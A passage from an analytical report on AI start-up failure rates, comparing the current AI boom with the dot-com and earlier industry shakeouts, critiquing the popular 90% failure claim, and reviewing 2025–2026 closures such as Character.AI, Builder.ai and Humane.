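| Both fail | 7% |

An investor who bets that the busy-quarter company will fail and the other will survive is right only 28% of the time. Even the busy-quarter company is more likely to survive than to fail. But among 1,000 start-ups from each quarter, about 350 from the busy quarter and 200 from the other would fail at these rates. That difference matters a great deal to a pension fund invested in hundreds of companies.

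Forecasts for a group of start-ups can still be badly wrong, because they all face the same funding market when they need more money. If that market is unusually bad, far more than 350 could fail, and investing in more start-ups from the same year would give little protection. An investor in 2021 could have known that the companies raising money then were riskier than usual, but not that by 2026 investors would be paying record sums for AI and little for ordinary software.

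## How many AI ventures are likely to fail

Many AI companies also raised their first funding in a hot market, so they are probably riskier than usual. If they close as fast as companies did in earlier new industries, between half and three-quarters of those operating at the end of 2026 will close by the end of 2031. That would be a severe shakeout, but well below the 90% that many websites predict. The number of closures is a poor guide to how much money investors will lose, because a few companies have received most of the investment.

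### What counts as failure

How many AI ventures fail depends on whether failure means closing, selling for less than investors put in, or continuing to operate while shares are worth less than investors paid. For example, Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A buyer called Smirks and Pangs then won an auction for its app, brand and models with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for some legal claims and a license to some of the company's intellectual property, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

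If the court approves the sale, Character.ai's app will stay open, so its users may not notice that the company failed. Goldfarb and colleagues would have counted it as a closure in their dot-com study because it found a buyer only after going bankrupt. The two bids total about a twentieth of the company's 2023 valuation of $1 billion, as reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). The 2023 investors may still have made money, because Google later hired the founders and paid to license the technology.

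Whether investors lose money also depends on the price they paid. Carta gives a median valuation of about $300 million for companies developing large AI models at Series A, compared with $55 million for companies outside AI. If one company of each kind later sold for $100 million, the first company's investors would lose two-thirds of their money, while the second's would nearly double theirs. (This ignores later funding rounds and any contract that entitles investors to be repaid first.)

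Companies also close products without failing themselves. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut down Sora, its six-month-old video app. The website Dang.ai had listed 1,895 discontinued AI tools by November 20, 2026. In *AI这一年，倒下的APP们*, 象先志 (2026) warns against reading this as a count of failed companies, since some of the tools merged with others or changed their names.

Market exit is the only one of these definitions with comparable figures for several earlier industries, so it is the best basis for an estimate.

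### Where the 90% figure comes from

The claim that 90% of AI start-ups fail goes back at least to September 2024, when the AI advisory group AI4SP published *Why 90% of AI Startups Fail?* (quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz, 2026). ChatGPT was then less than two years old, so nobody could have known how many of the companies founded after its release would last.

Later versions differ on what the 90% means. Master of Code Global builds AI software for clients. Roaming Pigs' *Why Most AI Startups Will Fail by 2027* appears on a personal website that advertises strategy advice, and Clarifai's *Why AI-Native Startups Fail* (2026) promotes the company's AI infrastructure.

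| Source | Claim | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| Master of Code Global | 90% of AI start-ups failed in 2025, compared with about 70% of other technology ventures | None |
| Roaming Pigs | 90% will fail by 2027 | Unnamed "startup failure rate research" |
| Clarifai | About 90% close within their first year | Unnamed studies from 2025 and 2026 |

All three sell help to founders worried about failing. The first two also cite NANDA's 95% figure, which is about AI projects inside large organizations, not how many start-ups close.

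The number probably comes from an older saying that nine out of ten start-ups of any kind fail. A journalist admitted in Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2017) to carelessly repeating that statistic, and rejected it based on data from the investment firm Cambridge Associates.

Clarifai's version is the easiest to test, because if nine in ten AI start-ups closed in their first year, the median age at closure would be less than a year. The median was 2.3 years among AI companies that closed with SimpleClosure's help in the first half of 2026. These companies may have lasted longer than most, since they could pay for an orderly closure. But only 3% of the dot-coms in Goldfarb and colleagues' sample, most of which had no investors, closed in their first year.

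The prediction for 2027 would require a much higher closure rate than any in the industries that Goldfarb and colleagues compared. For 90% of the companies operating at the start of 2026 to close by the end of 2027, about 68% of those remaining would have to close each year. The highest rate in the comparison was in 1921, when 30% of American tire makers left the market.

The claim that 90% of AI ventures will fail is hard to dispute but not very useful unless it includes a date. If companies failed at the dot-com rate of 14% a year, 90% would be gone after about 15 years. SimpleClosure's *State of Startup Shutdowns* (2025) similarly gives no date when it states that 93% of start-ups "ultimately shut down," a figure that could include companies that had served their customers for decades.

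### Four scenarios for the next five years

If the same share of companies closes every year, the share left is:

share left = (1 − yearly exit rate)^years

The failure rates are 14%, from internet companies after the crash, and 21%, from car makers during their shakeout. The 30% rate, from tire makers, represents a single bad year.

| Scenario | Left after five years | Gone after five years |
|---|---|---|
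| 14% every year | 47% | 53% |
| 14% in four years, 30% in one | 38% | 62% |
| 21% every year | 31% | 69% |
| 21% in four years, 30% in one | 27% | 73% |

Nobody can calculate how likely each of these scenarios is. The first two seem more plausible, because the 21% rate comes from only two years of the car industry, and the table applies it to five. The 14% rate already comes from a crash, so adding a year at 30% assumes that AI companies will fail at a higher rate than the dot-coms did.

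The final number is the same whether the bad year comes first or last, but the figures in between are very different. If the bad year is 2031, 55% of the companies in the second scenario will still be operating at the end of 2030, and the boom may look as if it ended gently.

The estimate depends most on the yearly failure rate. Raising it from 14% to 15% lowers the share of companies that survive five years from about 47% to 44%. Earlier evidence indicates that companies funded in hot markets fail more often, which is a reason to expect a rate above 14%, although the dot-com sample also came from a hot market.

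The definition of failure matters almost as much. If every acquisition counts as a closure, the dot-com closure rate rises to about 16% a year, which would leave 42% of companies after five years. All four scenarios start with companies that already have a product on sale. About a fifth of the internet ventures in the sample never launched. If AI ventures are similar, 37% of those with a business plan would launch a product and still have it on the market five years later.

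Investors' losses could be much more common than closures. Among the 138 best-funded companies in the dot-com sample, only 17 had given investors a chance to cash out by 2004. If "failure" means that investors had not got their money back by then, the failure rate was at least 88%. Some of the other companies may have paid off later, but the popular guess of 90% describes investors' returns far more accurately than it describes closures.

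### How the AI boom differs from the dot-com boom

AI companies have found paying customers faster than dot-com companies did. Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while Webvan sold $395,000 of groceries in the first half of 1999. Wallstreetcn's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了* reports an estimate by the data company Sensor Tower that in-app purchases in generative AI apps nearly tripled in 2025, to more than $5 billion. Earning revenue sooner should lower the closure rate, but a few large companies receive most of the revenue.

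Rich technology companies provide much of the funding for the AI boom. Alphabet and Microsoft can keep investing through a bad year, while the stock market investors who had funded the dot-coms left within months. But the big technology companies mainly support the largest model developers. A start-up that sells scheduling software gains little from Microsoft's profits, and Microsoft may sell a competing product.

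Competition from model developers is probably the most important reason to expect more closures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models to other software companies and also release products that compete with those companies' own. Telephone companies, by contrast, carried the dot-coms' traffic but rarely opened online shops. One founder told Wallstreetcn that model developers were moving into applications while business customers were learning to judge AI for themselves, which puts pressure on the companies between them.

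Three other differences affect the size of the losses more than the number of closures. The first is the concentration of money. CB Insights' *Runaway runway* (2026) found that hundreds of start-ups that had shut down since 2023 had raised $17.5 billion in total. OpenAI raised seven times as much in a single round in early 2026. If OpenAI failed, it would add only one closure but could cost investors more than all of those start-ups together.

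Debt also spreads losses beyond shareholders. Most dot-coms raised money by selling shares, while telecom companies took on more than $1 trillion of debt. AI borrowing could exceed that, at least before adjusting for inflation, since the circular deals the IMF examined already involve $650 billion of debt.

Finally, chips lose their value much sooner than fiber-optic cable, so lenders who seize them have to find a new user quickly. If a chip loses its value evenly over five years, it loses 30% of its original value during a bankruptcy that leaves it idle for 18 months.

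Faster revenue should reduce the number of closures, while competition from model developers should increase it, so this comparison gives no strong reason to move far from the range of 14% to 21% a year. It does suggest that the average loss per failure will be much larger than it was after 2000.

### Model developers

A company that develops its own large models can fail if a competitor's model is better or cheaper, or if investors stop funding its research before revenue can cover it. OpenAI is the largest company facing these risks. Its operating loss was $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the $122 billion it raised in early 2026 would last about nine quarters. The cash may last longer, because operating losses usually include non-cash expenses, such as shares given to employees.

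Shareholders would lose money first. They include venture funds, large technology companies and, since Anthropic's listing, members of the public. Cloud companies that own shares in the developers would also lose orders.

Even then, the models would probably stay available. A large developer's models and staff would be valuable to a competitor, and customers would still want the service. Few developers are this large, so what happens to them will hardly affect the share of AI ventures that close.

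Smaller developers can try to avoid failure by no longer making their own models. Character.AI did this and built on models that others had released for anyone to use. This cut its costs, but competitors could then copy more of what it offered.

### Data-center companies

Heavily indebted data-center companies such as CoreWeave can fail if rents for computing power fall before they repay their loans, if a large customer cannot pay, or if lenders demand too much interest when the companies need to refinance. A long contract gives little protection if the customer goes bankrupt, because the customer can then stop paying no matter how many years remain.

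Suppose a company buys $100 of chips with $20 from shareholders and $80 from lenders. If the chips turn out to be worth only $50, the shareholders lose all $20 and the lenders lose $30. Because lenders have financed so much of the equipment, they could lose more in total than shareholders, although shareholders would lose a larger share of their own money.

A failed data center would probably keep running under a new owner, as the transatlantic cable did. The new owner's lower prices would then put pressure on data-center companies that still had to repay their full debts.

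### Companies selling applications

Most AI ventures are probably application companies, which build products on other companies' models, so they will largely determine the overall closure rate. They all face the risk that a model developer will start giving away what they sell. Relay, whose software automated office tasks, closed in August 2026 after five years, and its staff joined Google's Chrome team. According to InternetUA's *Кладовище штучного інтелекту - вже відкрилося* (2026), OpenAI, Google and others had built similar automation into their own products.

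Some companies survive such competition at great cost to their investors. Jasper, which used OpenAI's GPT-3 model to write marketing copy, was once worth $1.5 billion. ChatGPT then made that ability widely available, and Jasper laid off staff, replaced its chief executive and turned to managing marketing work for businesses, Wallstreetcn reports. Jasper is still operating, so a count of closures would not reflect its fall in value.

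Application companies also pay model developers for every use, so a popular product with low prices can lose more money as it grows. But these companies don't have to buy chips, they can switch to a cheaper model, and small ones can survive without investors, as many dot-coms did.

Venture funds and their limited partners bear most of the financial loss when these companies close. In SimpleClosure's *State of Startup Shutdowns 2024*, 60% of failed start-ups had nothing left to return. Founders who planned to return money had an average of $630,000 left, about 10% of what they had raised. If both groups of start-ups had raised similar amounts, investors would have recovered about four cents of each dollar.

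### Closures and sales in 2025 and 2026

Builder.ai, a British company that sold AI-assisted software development, was the first well-known AI company to go bankrupt in this boom. Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund had invested in it. When it sought an emergency loan, it told lenders to expect $220 million of sales in 2024, but the real figure was about $50 million, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025).

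Viola Credit had lent Builder.ai $50 million. In May 2025 it seized $37 million from the company's accounts, leaving $5 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). The Deep Dive's *The Fall of Builder.ai* reported that the company also owed $85 million to Amazon and $30 million to Microsoft. If Viola kept what it took, it lost far less than either the shareholders or the suppliers stood to lose, and Microsoft was both a shareholder and a supplier.

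The case is weak evidence of how likely honest AI companies are to fail. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* notes that the American proceedings were largely about allegations of fraud and of exaggerated claims about the company's AI.

Character.AI's bankruptcy is more informative because many people did use its product. It had 20 million monthly users in early 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes the finances that its chief executive described to the court:

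| Character.AI | Average or peak per month |
|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing costs, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing costs, January to August 2026 | About $7.0 million |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | $5.3 million |

Character.ai halved its computing costs in two years, but its revenue in its best month would still not have covered the lower bill, let alone salaries and legal fees. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Families had sued over teenagers who harmed or killed themselves after using the app. But the company told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without the lawsuits, Koebler reports.

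Character.AI struggled because its millions of users paid very little. That is a warning for chatbots that depend on free users, but much less so for companies that sell AI to businesses. Koebler goes too far in taking the case as evidence that the economics of AI don't work, since serving customers cost Anthropic only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026.

Several smaller companies have closed outright, including Woebot and Phind (象先志), Humane (InternetUA, *Кладовище ШІ*, 2026), Yupp (Wallstreetcn), and Ollie (Chen, *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App*, 2026).

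| Company | Product | Money raised | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | Mental health chatbot | Over $100 million | 2025 |
| Humane | Wearable AI device | $230 million | Closed, with its assets going to HP |
| Phind | AI search engine | Not given | Announced January 2026, a month after raising money |
| Yupp | Site for comparing AI models | $33 million | Announced March 2026 |
| Ollie | Assistant for families | $7.5 million | November 2026 |

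Yupp had attracted 1.3 million users in less than a year. Its founders said comparing chatbot answers mattered less as models improved and people began using AI agents. Ollie's chief executive said competition from other assistants had kept it from growing fast enough to raise more money. Both companies' users wanted AI but had better or cheaper ways to get it. These examples don't show how common closures are, because journalists choose companies that are well known or have a good story.

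Sales to other companies are more common than famous bankruptcies. *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026) reports that AI start-ups bought 195 other AI start-ups in 2026 up to early October, more than in all of 2025. Some of the sellers were probably close to running out of money, while others were attractive businesses, and the total does not separate them.

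In an acquihire, the buyer mainly wants the staff. SimpleClosure reports that PitchBook counted 322 such deals for AI companies in 2025, up from 181 in 2024. An acquihire can look like a success in a list of acquisitions even if the product disappears. Large companies have also hired a start-up's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the company. Google did this with the programming start-up Windsurf in a $2.4 billion deal, and another start-up, Cognition, then bought the rest of Windsurf. PYMNTS counted at least six similar arrangements since early 2024 and noted that they often left the start-up struggling.

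### Why it is too early to measure survival

Companies founded since the start of 2023 are less than four years old, so nobody can calculate their five-year survival rate before 2028. Early survival figures from the dot-com boom would have been badly misleading. By the end of 2000, nine months after the Nasdaq's peak, only 45 of the 788 companies in Goldfarb and colleagues' sample (about 6%) had closed, but four years later 52% were gone.

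AI companies made up 14.4% of the companies SimpleClosure closed in the first half of 2026, down from 17.7% two years earlier. Comparing that share with the 86% of American venture money that AI received makes it look more reassuring than it should, because it sets a share of companies against a share of dollars. AI's 43% share of venture deals is a fairer comparison, though it still ignores the companies' ages.

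AI companies can account for a small share of closures simply because they are young. Suppose 14% of 1,000 older software companies close in a year, but only 3% of 1,000 new AI companies do, because they are in their first year. The AI companies are half of the total but account for only 30 of 170 closures, or 18%. They could still close at the same rates as the older companies did at each age.

SimpleClosure's report is also inconsistent about the trend. It says that the firm had the fewest AI closures in its history, but it says elsewhere that AI's share of closures fell only because other closures increased.

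The ages of the AI companies that have closed may overstate how quickly AI companies fail. Their median age was 2.3 years, compared with 3.8 years for software subscription companies. But half of the AI companies were founded in 2024 or later, and a company founded in January 2024 was at most two and a half years old when it closed in the first half of 2026.

Because of recent funding, it will take even longer to learn how many AI ventures will fail. A company that raised its last round in June 2026 would close around the fall of 2028 if it took the median time SimpleClosure found between last round and closure. SimpleClosure expects the outcomes of current AI companies to become clear over the next two to three years.

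To measure the failure rate well, researchers would need to list every AI company launched in a given year, including those without investors, and check several years later whether each product was still available. They could start the list now from archived websites, before the companies that close quietly become impossible to find.
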